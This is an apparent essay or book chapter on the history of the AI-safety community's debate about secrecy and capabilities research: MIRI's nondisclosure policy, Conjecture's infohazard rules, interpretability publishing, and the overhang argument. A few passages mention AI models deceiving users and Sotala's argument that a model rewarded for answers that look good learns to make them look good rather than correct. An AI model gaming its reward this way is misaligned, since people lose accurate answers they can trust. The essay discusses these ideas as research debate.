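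Soares's last reason was that several researchers, including himself, had noticed that they flinched away from ideas if they hadn't yet considered what those ideas might do for capabilities. When MIRI held retreats from which nobody would share anything, people said they could think more freely. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and worry about its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. These self-reports are weak evidence of better research, but they suggest that the norm hindered theorists more than their choice of subject would imply. Soares thought the ideas they had been avoiding might include most of the deep ones they were looking for.

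### What the policy cost and what came of it

MIRI expected substantial costs:

- it would be harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were;
- researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights;
- MIRI would get less feedback from outside;
- donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support;
- keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

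It planned to work hard on recruitment, was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and expected to suffer the remaining drawbacks in full.

The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the decision the most extreme reaction yet to worries about open publication. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organization to take this step, if only because others could learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future.

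Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought the policy made sense for an organization that cared only about research progress, but was a very bad way to build a field. Another commenter pointed out that the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs might still be students, who could learn MIRI's way of thinking only from its publications. A third was planning a dissertation on related problems and feared it would duplicate results that MIRI had kept private.

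MIRI's secrecy soon made its progress hard to measure. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on agent foundations, had predicted how much progress it would make in five areas during 2018. He later rated the published results and found that MIRI had fallen short of his predictions in three areas and met them in two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected, so the ratings weren't a good guide to how the year had gone. MIRI made no such predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

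In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff who had worked on the research left.

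Clark had hoped for evidence about secrecy, but one failed project provides very little. Outside critics might have found a mistake early, or they might have been as stuck as MIRI was. The damage to fundraising seems to have been modest, since MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020. However, two-thirds of that came from Open Philanthropy, which could presumably ask questions in private. Secrecy probably prevented little harm, although MIRI could not have known that in 2018. The project never produced a workable alternative to gradient descent, so it probably had little to offer a company building AI.

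### Conjecture's rules

The research MIRI kept private avoided deep learning. Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022, wanted to do alignment research on large language models, and its staff thought serious work of this kind would almost certainly turn up ways to make models more capable. With its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), Conjecture tried to turn the norm into company procedure. It published the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them and other groups could adopt something similar.

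Conjecture's policy defined an infohazard as information that brings AGI nearer, and it required every project to be secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one could be open to a looser group, such as the staff of another alignment organization. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start out secret. Publishing a private project required the agreement of everyone working on it and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Connor Leahy, who ran the company, had access to everything. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior managers, would lose their job.

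Conjecture justified the short lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each person keeps it with probability p, independently of the others, then n people all keep it with probability pⁿ. For 30 people, that is 74 per cent if p is 0.99, but only 21 per cent if p is 0.95 and 4 per cent if p is 0.9. Telling only five people raises the probability from 21 to 77 per cent when p is 0.95. The drawback is that colleagues can't help with a project they don't know about, and Conjecture acknowledged that most ideas are valuable only because they give other people ideas.

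The policy gave five examples of disclosures to avoid, all about training networks faster. They ranged from leaking code to revealing that Conjecture was interested in a technique others had already published. Rob Bensinger's version of the norm likewise covered announcements that something can be done.

A reader complained that the document explained how to handle a dangerous idea but said little about how to recognize one. This is a serious gap for alignment researchers, who seldom set out to train networks faster. If they discover how a model recalls a name from earlier in a text, the five examples don't help them decide whether to keep the finding private.

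### Should interpretability researchers publish?

Mechanistic interpretability produces many discoveries of this kind. Its researchers try to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. If they succeed, people may be able to check whether a model is deceiving them, but they may also see how to build a better model.

Soares had long praised interpretability research in public, and still did in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood networks well enough to matter for alignment, they would stumble on serious capability gains first, and would need to start keeping their results private before those gains came. He wanted researchers at different organizations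 to share results freely with one another while promising not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capabilities research that companies were publishing.

The promise is important because ordinary secrecy would still allow an interpretability team at an AI company to share a result with the colleagues who train the company's models.

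Later that month Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked several researchers for their views and added their own in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan thought publication was clearly good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. They said publishing lets more people work on the problem, helps newcomers get jobs, brings in academics, and makes researchers check their results more carefully. They also described three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. A researcher might find an improvement directly, a finding might give someone else an idea for one, or better tools might let developers test changes to a model faster. They knew of two papers that illustrated the second way, but no case of the first.

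Hobbhahn and Chan were not very reassured by this record, because interpretability hadn't done much for alignment either. One of the people they consulted, who gave only the name Lucius, thought researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write a program by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who understood that much could probably also design much better models, since developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post compared neural-network theory to quantum mechanics, which applies equally to reactors and bombs. If the comparison holds, any interpretability result strong enough to help alignment could also advance capabilities, so only results too weak to be useful would be safe to publish.

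Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that many techniques that make a network easier to understand also make it perform worse, and he thought publishing those might be especially valuable. He also thought researchers should often avoid doing work that is too risky to publish. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. He wanted a large field that valued understanding, and said he would be sad if it came to reward people for making models better. He thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, but that trying to trace every indirect effect would only paralyse people.

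Both sides appealed to the small size of the alignment field. Some commenters said that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, a published result speeds up interpretability far more in proportion. Others said that capabilities researchers would use the result first, because improving a model is easier than aligning it. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, each working 250 days a year. A result saves ten days' work for every alignment researcher and for 100 of the capabilities researchers. Each group saves 1,000 days, which is 4 per cent of a year's work for the alignment field but only 0.04 per cent for capabilities. But if the result leads to a cheaper design that every developer adopts, capabilities research could easily gain as much in proportion as alignment, or more.

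Hobbhahn and Chan thought a few findings would account for most of the effect, good or bad. A researcher who has published five minor results without doing harm has therefore learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

People's views also depended on how they expected interpretability to succeed. If it needs one great insight, a small group might keep the insight secret without losing much. A commenter called 1a3orn expected it to succeed more as software does, through thousands of people using shared tools, complaining about them and making small repairs. In that case, secrecy would greatly hinder progress. He would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. James Payor, who had joined MIRI in 2018, replied to such arguments that someone can build a system they don't understand from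 parts they do understand. He admired Anthropic's research on the internal circuits of language models but still expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended choosing an audience for each result. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted people, post it on an alignment forum, put a paper online or submit it to a large conference, and each step reaches more people who don't care about alignment. They thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest results to publish, methods for detecting what a network represents were safer, and further examples of a known mechanism were safer still. They advised caution by default because nobody can withdraw an idea from the internet, but they told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

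### From induction heads to H3

The two papers they had in mind drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are among the best-understood parts of a language model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to take in information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several attention heads that pick out different information. An induction head continues patterns that have occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned Mrs Pemberton and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Pemberton" more probable.

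This takes two steps. A head in an early layer marks each token with the token that came before it, so "Pemberton" carries a mark for "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer finds the token with that mark, "Pemberton", and copies it. Anthropic's researchers argued in 2022 that such heads may explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

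In December 2022 another group published H3, a design for language models that replaces most or all of the attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows roughly as n² for a text of n tokens. H3 belongs to a family called state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text, and the computation it needs grows as n log n. Lengthening a text from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the computation by about 100 for attention and about 13 for H3.

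Earlier state-space models were worse at language than models with attention, and H3's designers used a test based on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models a string of arbitrary symbols in which one special symbol appeared twice, the second time at the end, and the model had to produce the symbol that had followed it the first time. Models with attention could do this, but earlier state-space models did badly. The designers then built H3, a state-space model meant to remember tokens and compare them with later ones, and it passed the test.

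Induction heads were a core motivation for both papers, as both teams confirmed to Hobbhahn and Chan. Chan later explained that he and Hobbhahn wrote their post partly because H3 had alarmed safety researchers. The case shows that a published description of what one network does can become a design target for another in less than a year.

This example does not show how much sooner better models arrived as a result. The task is a simple memory test, and the designers also used a second one that didn't come from interpretability, so they might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper. Their best language models kept two attention layers. Chan said in 2023 that other researchers had also credited interpretability with advances, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to the best models.

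That judgement now looks a little early. Mamba, a more successful state-space design published at the end of 2023, reused part of H3 and was also tested on induction heads. Several companies have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Still, Anthropic's paper was one influence among many, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much it contributed.

The benefit to alignment is just as hard to estimate. One critic of open publication could name only one new alignment method that had come out of interpretability, a way of steering a model by adding to its internal activity while it runs. Others replied that most interpretability researchers were trying to understand networks in general and had not promised quick applications. That reply is fair, but it could equally explain why interpretability had produced few capability gains.

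### Open publication in 2025

Interpretability researchers have continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) lists the most important problems the field had yet to solve. Its authors came from competing companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities and non-profits. The two lead authors worked at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn had co-founded, and their co-authors included Nanda and Casper. Publishing such a list is nearly the opposite of Conjecture's system, which was meant to hide even an interest in particular techniques.

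Joint papers don't rule out secrecy about particular results. Anthropic has said that it doesn't consider any whole area of research safe to publish. It says it weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases. Outsiders can't tell how many results fail such a review.

Open interpretability research has also mostly avoided the criticism directed at RLHF. Richard Ngo accuses alignment researchers of having done a great deal to advance AI, but he singles out Anthropic's early interpretability research for praise in *What just happened?* and says he is inclined to favour scientific communication in general.

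### Credit for ideas kept secret

Researchers get citations and perhaps a job for publishing, but usually nothing for keeping a dangerous idea private. ACS, an alignment research group in Prague, says it withheld ideas about giving language models a scratchpad, where they can write out intermediate steps before answering, and received no recognition for doing so. Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for early experiments with GPT-3, similarly held back chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step in words.

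Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, which have a model write out intermediate steps before answering, would have been valuable results to withhold. A model that must immediately give the total price of 17 boxes at 23 dollars each has to do the whole multiplication inside the network. With a scratchpad, it can write 230, then 161, and add them to get 391. Researchers at Google and elsewhere published the scratchpad idea in late 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in early 2022, and today's reasoning models rely on the same principle.

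One reply is that having an idea is a small part of an advance. Someone also has to choose it from many others, test it on large models, show that it works and persuade other people to use it. Many people who experimented with GPT-3 may have noticed that it did better when it wrote out its steps, but most of them couldn't do the rest. On this view, ACS and Janus gave up less by staying silent than it seems, and their silence also did less good.

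The effect of keeping a result private also depends on how many other groups might find it. Suppose ten other groups might have the same idea, each at a random time and after an average wait of five years. The first of them will have it after about six months on average, so one group can delay the idea by roughly that long by keeping quiet. With 100 groups, the delay would be about 18 days. Six months could still matter a great deal if the idea is important, and silence could matter more if several groups that would have published all hold back.

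Rewarding researchers for keeping results private would require evidence that they had done so. A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a document, while keeping the document itself private. When the document is released later, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This proves that the researcher had the idea when the hash was published, but not that they understood its importance or kept quiet for the sake of safety. They might have lost interest, or lacked the computers to test it. They could also publish hashes for 50 speculative ideas and later reveal only the one that someone else made famous.

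Colleagues may know what a researcher has withheld, and a funder could rely on their word to reward the researcher for withholding it. But those colleagues are often friends, and a funder who learns about the withheld ideas becomes one more person who has to keep them secret. Publishing is a much safer way for a young researcher with no reputation to get a job.

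## 2022 to 2023: should people who fear AI risk practise deep learning?

Alignment researchers who work on deep learning usually learn it in university groups and companies that are trying to improve their models. In 2022 and 2023, people worried about AI risk were recruiting for alignment research while telling one another, more openly than before, not to help AI advance. A commenter on Soares's request described alignment as one of the few important fields "whose closest-related jobs/majors make the problem worse".

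### How the norm became explicit

By the middle of 2022, most people on LessWrong seemed to Kaj Sotala to think that pure capabilities research was bad. Sotala, who had once done research on AI strategy, argued for the opposite view in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022). Someone who replied to him thought the negative attitude was only two months old. They said the forum had seemed mostly neutral until that April, when they published a post asking why people weren't more negative.

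The April post compared AGI to an Iranian nuclear bomb. Israel builds defences against missiles, but it also tries to delay the bomb through sanctions, sabotage and defections, and every day of delay is a gain. Many people on LessWrong feared AGI more than such a bomb, and some had little hope for alignment. The author couldn't understand why they weren't trying to persuade researchers at companies such as DeepMind to stop. The author later wrote that people had discussed the question so little that Elon Musk could respond to worries about AI by starting what was essentially a capabilities company.

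Another user remembered a negative attitude going back much further, citing an old discussion of OpenAI. People there had given secondhand reports that machine-learning researchers had received death threats and were afraid of being murdered by rationalists, as members of the forum's community call themselves. The April post's author replied that the criticism in that discussion was about OpenAI's plan to give AI to everyone, not capabilities research in general.

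The older documents suggest that people had long held this scruple, but that publicly demanding others act on it was new. Yudkowsky's doubts about economic growth in 2013, MIRI's criteria for choosing problems in 2014 and its secrecy from 2018 were all restrictions that people placed on their own work. The April post tried to persuade strangers to give up their work. One commenter had already been discussing the idea with people for about five years. He had argued against it for most of that time, and changed his mind partly because his median date for AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030.

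Pessimism about alignment seems to have led people to consider slowing AI down. Recent advances had made AGI within 10 or 15 years look credible, and Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected humanity to fail at alignment. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, written in the same weeks, complained that MIRI could have told everyone else to try something different if it thought alignment wasn't working. Slowing AI down is one of the few options left for people who expect alignment to fail, while those who expect it to succeed in time have little reason to try.

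### The case for holding back

In December 2022 Bensinger set out why Soares thought capabilities work was a bad idea for the time being. One reason was the argument about serial time. Another was that researchers already had plenty of systems to study and understood far less about them than they could. Soares granted that a working AGI would allow very good experiments, but he expected people to have too little time to learn from them. On this view, capabilities work could help alignment and still do harm on balance.

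Soares also wanted the field to run experiments on machine-learning systems rather than rely only on abstract theory. His version of the norm allows people to work on deep learning as long as they avoid improving it. This is hard for students because supervisors and employers mostly reward improvements.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) was stricter. It argued that anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe should treat speeding up AGI much as most people treat stealing, which may occasionally be necessary but needs an overwhelming justification. A plausible argument was not enough, because people can gain money, papers and prestige by finding arguments for capabilities work. Any group can also go ahead without the others' consent. If ten groups consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly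 judging it worthwhile, there is about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one will do it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, did not recognize these incentives. He wrote in the comments that his main influences had been a wish to do something important and social pressure from effective altruists and rationalists to work on safety instead of capabilities. He also thought hardly anyone had tried to persuade alignment researchers to advance capabilities; the examples he could think of were a few paragraphs by Paul Christiano, a short comment of his own and Sotala's short post. But Shah was describing people who already had jobs in alignment. A student comparing job offers is more exposed to the incentives Conjecture had in mind.

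Conjecture also argued that a small advance today can bring disaster much closer, because progress compounds. Its graph showed two exponential curves, one of them raised slightly at an early point, that reached a lethal level of AI at very different times. Shah replied that the "small" rise in the graph was as much progress as everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. He was right about the mathematics. If capabilities grow as C(t) = C₀e^(kt), an advance that multiplies them by 1 + ε brings every later level nearer by

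ln(1 + ε) / k

If capabilities double every year, a 10 per cent improvement saves about seven weeks, whether someone makes it now or ten years from now.

One of the post's authors answered with an example. An extra $2 billion of investment that grows by 20 per cent a year becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money is still the same share of the total. Early advances are especially harmful only if they raise the growth rate itself, for instance by attracting people who would otherwise never have worked on AI. ChatGPT may have done this, but the graph is not evidence that early advances raise the growth rate.

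### Can people learn deep learning without advancing it?

Avoiding machine learning may leave people unable to tell good alignment ideas from bad ones. One critic of Soares's position thought that much conceptual alignment work was fairly confused, and that it was extremely hard to distinguish progress from "compelling falsehoods" without real systems that plan and pursue goals. Another suggested that Yudkowsky spend six months trying to make an AI good at Atari games, and expected him to come back better at alignment and less convinced that AGI was imminent. Ngo made the milder point in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the AI safety movement's technical enthusiasm had typically been for decision theory or agent foundations more than for machine learning.

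Defenders of the norm replied that learning a subject isn't the same as advancing it. One of them had just spent six months studying reinforcement learning and transformers, the networks behind modern language models, without improving on what people could already do.

The man who recommended Atari thought this missed what makes practice useful. When he was learning deep learning, he kept thinking of improvements and trying them. Usually they failed, had already been done, or turned out to be more complicated than he had expected, and he learned a great deal from finding out which. If he had been afraid of advancing AI, he would have dropped each idea untested. He would have understood less, and he would have become more frightened because he still believed he had plenty of ways to improve AI. He thought a doctoral student who held back like this for years would seriously harm their own development.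 In October 2023 a LessWrong post made a similar complaint in its title, "I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines".

His main opponent agreed that people should try out their ideas, but thought they could do this by reproducing published results and testing how robust they are. He also doubted that most doctoral research in machine learning affects the frontier at all. Before GPT, for example, many researchers spent years adapting small networks to particular language tasks, and general models later made much of that work obsolete. He did not think that records on Atari games mattered much to the most advanced AI either. If he was right, trying to set an Atari record is a good project for a worried student, since it gives practice in competing at little risk. By this point the two disagreed mostly about projects close to the frontier, which few students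 get to work on.

The Atari man also argued that one promising student's effect on when AGI arrives is about zero. His opponent replied that most people's effect on alignment is also about zero, so the two effects have to be compared. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 researchers are advancing AI, and that their work accounts for half of all progress and computing power for the rest. An average student who joined them for five years would bring AGI forward by a little over two hours. If 300 people were working on alignment when AGI arrived, together they would lose about four weeks of one person's work. On these invented figures, training that made the student even slightly better at alignment for the rest of a career would outweigh that loss.

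The average may be misleading, because a few results probably account for most of the progress. Both sides advised students who stumble on something important to keep it secret. This is easiest for people learning alone, who are also the least likely to have the computing power to make such a discovery. A doctoral student has to publish to graduate, and a company will use what its employees discover whether or not it publishes.

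Many people nevertheless planned to learn at a company and move to alignment later. In 2022 one effective altruist complained of constantly meeting people who worked on capabilities or sold AI products, in a community that supposedly thought such work terrible. Someone replied that capabilities work was the best training for many future safety researchers, and that a career split equally between the two was probably much better than not working on AI at all. The complainant suspected that most of these people never moved to safety. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how many did, though the argument for training at a company depends on that number.

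A commenter on Soares's request wanted alignment organizations to hire talented people on a massive scale to keep them out of capabilities research. Another objected that this would encourage people to go into capabilities so that someone would pay them to leave. The first commenter suggested setting salaries slightly below what those people could earn elsewhere. The objector preferred more support for students and independent researchers, who had to choose between learning job skills and learning about alignment in their spare time.

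Christiano tried to estimate how much alignment researchers should worry about side effects when they choose a project. He multiplied three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1 to 10 per cent.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 per cent.
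- C is how many times worse it is to advance capabilities by a month than it is good to advance safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

A × B × C gives the harm from side effects as a share of the good the safety work does. He first estimated this at 1 to 10 per cent, then settled on about 1 per cent after some corrections. Avoiding whole subjects seemed to him much more harmful. He guessed that ruling out 30 per cent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30 per cent less of everything, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

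Christiano thought that most people who disagreed with him estimated B to be higher. If alignment researchers speed up capabilities as much as capabilities researchers do, B is 1 and the harm is 10 to 100 per cent of the benefit. But B can be very high for one project, as with RLHF, even if it is low on average, so the estimate supports doing some deep-learning work more than it supports ignoring side effects.

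### If only the worried people leave

A norm that people follow because they worry about AI risk will remove the worried people from AI research and leave the others. The Atari man imagined that a fifth of capabilities researchers were very worried about alignment and all switched to working on it. He thought AI progress would slow by only 5 to 10 per cent, since about half of it comes from computing power and the remaining researchers would do some of the work the others had left. That would delay AGI by one to two years if it was 20 years away, and by three to seven months if it was five years away.

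He conceded that alignment research would be further along as a result, but thought that most of the researchers building AGI would no longer worry about it and would be used to ignoring the people who did. He thought the greatest danger was that someone at a leading laboratory would start a self-improving system without ever considering that it could go wrong. He believed a worried colleague in the same room might prevent this.

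The April post questioned whether worried researchers restrain anyone if their own work is bringing AGI closer, and compared them to Iranian nuclear scientists who stay in their jobs to keep an eye on the radicals. Bensinger and Soares held that each person who refrains from such work helps a little, whatever the others do. Their argument holds for the time gained, but it doesn't address the worry about who would be left doing the work. The value of a worried colleague depends on whether companies listen to such people when listening means giving something up, and in 2022 there was little evidence about that.

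The other danger was that machine-learning researchers would stop listening. The commenter who had opposed the idea for years compared AI with climate change. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though almost all climate scientists agree about the harm. Limiting them would be much harder if there were no climate scientists and the only recognized experts were oil-industry engineers and executives. He thought people worried about AGI were in roughly that position, so they needed to win over the AI industry's experts and avoid antagonizing them. Another critic expected that researchers who had once heard that their work was hastening the apocalypse would ignore better arguments later.

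The April post describes an attempt at this with EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released large language models for anyone to use. The post's author joined the group's online chat, told the members that their work was shortening the time left and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. By the end, some had agreed that they should not have published a particular technique, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work. Soon afterwards the group made more effort to use its models for alignment research, though the author didn't know whether the conversation had caused this. But most of the people involved already accepted the arguments about AI risk, so the episode is weak evidence of how researchers who had never heard those arguments would react.

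### Sotala's case for capabilities research

According to these objections, the norm harms alignment more than it helps. Sotala went further and argued that capabilities research might be good for alignment. He had given up AI strategy research because everything he wrote depended on what AGI would be like, and a single wrong assumption could make a whole paper meaningless. He thought alignment researchers had a similar problem, and that only progress in AI would solve it.

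His main evidence was that deep learning had recently put people in a better position to study alignment. Redwood Research, an alignment group in Berkeley, was experimenting on language models in ways that nobody could have earlier. If deep learning had arrived later and AGI had followed it more quickly, groups like Redwood would have had less time.

He also expected commercial pressure to help. When InstructGPT lacked information about a subject, it would confidently make something up. A company that sells a question-answering system wants people to trust the answers, so its capabilities researchers also have reason to study this sort of deception. He hoped that many small lessons of this kind would add up.

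Sotala's last, more speculative reason was that a crucial part of alignment might have to wait for better capabilities. He argued that a model rewarded for answers that look good will learn to make them look good, even where that conflicts with being correct. People, however, often really want to help someone else get what that person wants, which seems to involve some understanding of other minds. He didn't think anyone could yet build this into an AI. One commenter objected to the argument about rewards, because people also reward each other for seeming friendly, and by the same logic no one would really be friendly.

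One commenter made a more basic objection, that most capabilities research doesn't try to understand anything. An engineer who tests a new engine and finds it runs surprisingly well has learned very little. To understand the engine, he would have to open it up and measure the temperature, pressure and friction inside. The commenter said AI developers mostly just run the engine. Sotala answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. He expected developers to turn to theory once they ran out of easy gains from trial and error.

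Developers have kept finding gains by trial and error, so nothing has forced them to make that change. Interpretability has grown, but largely because people chose to work on it. Sotala's reply still explains why some capabilities research had to come first, though it doesn't show that more was needed by 2022. Another commenter thought Sotala's argument had been stronger earlier, and that existing language models already gave alignment researchers plenty to do. Programmes to recruit and train those researchers were also new and would need years to produce results.

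### Ten years or six

A commenter on Sotala's post reduced the disagreement to a choice between two futures. In the first, people have ten years before AGI but don't see the kind of AI that will become AGI until the last two. In the second, they have only six years but can study that kind of AI the whole time.

Let a year of alignment research with the right kind of AI be worth 1, and a year without it be worth v. The ten-year future is worth 8v + 2 and the six-year future is worth 6, so the longer one is better if v is above 1/2. MIRI's theorists would have put v close to 1, because their work needed no trained models, while Sotala would presumably have put it near zero.

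This assumes that the number of alignment researchers stays the same. If it instead grows by 20 per cent a year, and the first year's work counts as 1 unit, the six-year future yields about 9.9 units. In the ten-year future, the last two years yield about 9.5 units, because by then there are more than four times as many researchers, and the first eight years add another 16.5v. The ten-year future is now better if v is above about 0.03, so even someone who thinks work done without the right kind of AI is nearly worthless should prefer it.

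This result is uncertain for two reasons. First, working AI systems may attract people to alignment, so the field might grow faster in the six-year future. Second, extra researchers don't speed up work that must happen in sequence. If that work can start only once the right kind of AI exists, six years for it are much better than two. Soares's argument about serial time therefore supports the norm only if people can do the sequential work before that AI exists.

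Another commenter thought the most important period was between near-AGI and AGI, when he expected 95 per cent of alignment progress to happen. If safety research looked well advanced, companies might reassure everyone and build AGI within two years. If it looked badly behind, alarmed governments might step in and extend the period to eight years. This is a strange argument for capabilities research because it counts equally against safety research. It also relies on alarmed governments reacting sensibly.

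### The overhang argument

Capabilities research might also make later progress more gradual. One commenter imagined an AGI in 1999 that could run only on a specialized supercomputer, when the world had just one or two of them. People could experiment on it fairly safely if it took years to build more such machines or adapt the program to ordinary ones. An AGI invented in 2029 might run on billions of existing computers at once. The unused computing power available to it is called an overhang.

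Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in a February 2023 essay about the company's plans. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He added that an early arrival made slow improvement more likely because there would be less spare computing power. The same reasoning counts against building more chips and data centres, since they add to the computing power that a later discovery could use.

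Christiano was more concerned with abilities that existing models have but people haven't noticed. If alignment researchers had avoided RLHF, he thought, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly once they discovered their mistake. In his comments on Conjecture's post he gave some rough numbers. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI only half a year closer, because training people, building chips and developing products all take time. People would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If r is the fraction of the lost time that they get back, and w is the value of a later year compared with a present one, the net effect is

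r × w − 1

If r is one half and w is 2, this comes to zero, so the acceleration does no harm. Christiano thought later years were considerably more valuable because more people would be working on safety and studying more relevant systems.

He thought that speeding up AI had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was harmful but less so than people assumed. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, AI would have reached its 2023 level in about 2018, five years early, and the world would probably have been safer. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it around GPT-2.

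Conjecture and Christiano also disagreed about chain-of-thought prompting. Conjecture said that players of AI Dungeon, a text game based on OpenAI's models, had known the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and that the delay in its spread had drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the trick became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on when AGI would arrive.

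*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, an April 2023 reply to Conjecture, argued for advancing AI where doing so makes society adapt most for the least danger. Its example was Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator that alerted artists and the public to what AI could do and, according to the post, was no more dangerous than a human artist. The post compared this to swinging a heavy pendulum towards a bad outcome to build enough momentum to reach a good one. A commenter pointed out that nobody knows how far the pendulum can safely swing, and that people would have to stop almost instantly when it got there. The author answered that people can choose what to accelerate, and that Stable Diffusion had hardly brought AGI nearer. That is a fair defence of advancing image generators, but a weaker one for the more capable language models that most alignment researchers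 wanted to study.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might resemble the human brain, made the most serious objection to the whole argument in his reply to Sotala. He argued that faster research now makes later progress more gradual only if something other than research is holding AGI back. Otherwise, speeding up research by N years is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for N years. They lose the work they would have done and get nothing in return, so r in Christiano's numbers is zero.

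Byrnes could find no large bottleneck of this sort. He believed the world already had more than enough hardware for superhuman AI and lacked only the right algorithms. Sotala had mentioned advances in neuroscience, but Byrnes counted those as capabilities research if they helped people invent such algorithms. He thought better software tools might save a few months. He also thought the most valuable alignment work was finding out which kinds of AI to build, which is useful only if it's done before someone builds the wrong kind.

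A researcher at AI Impacts had weak evidence for Byrnes's side. In a preliminary look at progress in AI and other technologies, he and his colleagues found no sign that a large advance changed the proportional rate of progress afterwards, whereas progress should have slowed if Christiano were right. But they had little data and had done no rigorous statistics, and the researcher still guessed that Christiano was right. Large language models have turned out to need far more computing power than Byrnes's view would suggest, which makes hardware a more plausible bottleneck than it seemed to Byrnes in 2022.

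In 2026 Ngo objected that people who expect a software-driven takeoff can't consistently rely on the overhang argument. In such a takeoff, AI systems take over AI research and very quickly improve their own algorithms on existing hardware. Using up spare computing power beforehand then does little to make the dangerous period gradual, while capabilities research brings it closer. A defender could answer that AI systems need computing power for their experiments, so a takeoff that begins with less of it should go more slowly. The argument would then partly hold, but only if the shortage slows the AI systems' research enough to make up for the years that human researchers have lost.

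## 2022 to 2024: attempts to define and measure the difference

Paul Christiano estimated the harm from side effects by multiplying three guesses, and people who disagreed with him mostly made different guesses. Dan Hendrycks, who blamed work on InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward, wanted researchers to run tests instead of relying on guesses. Under his version of the norm, a computer science student could train neural networks every day, as long as she checked how her methods affected the networks' general abilities.

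### Capabilities externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that greater intelligence can raise or lower existential risks, which are risks that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A more intelligent model avoids some accidents, but it can also do more damage, whether by itself or in the hands of someone who misuses it. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the model more intelligent therefore hasn't clearly made anyone safer. They called the unintended gain in general ability a capabilities externality.

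They recommended that researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as how well an image classifier withstands attempts to fool it. Researchers should then measure how the method affects scores that track general ability, such as rewards in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. At a minimum, a safety method should improve the balance between safety and general ability. More cautious researchers should aim to leave general ability roughly unchanged.

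Their main example was anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Image classifiers that do better on ImageNet also tend to be better at this, so anyone can improve anomaly detection by building a better classifier. Progress on safety in particular means doing better than that trend. One way to write this is

differential gain = ΔS − k × ΔC

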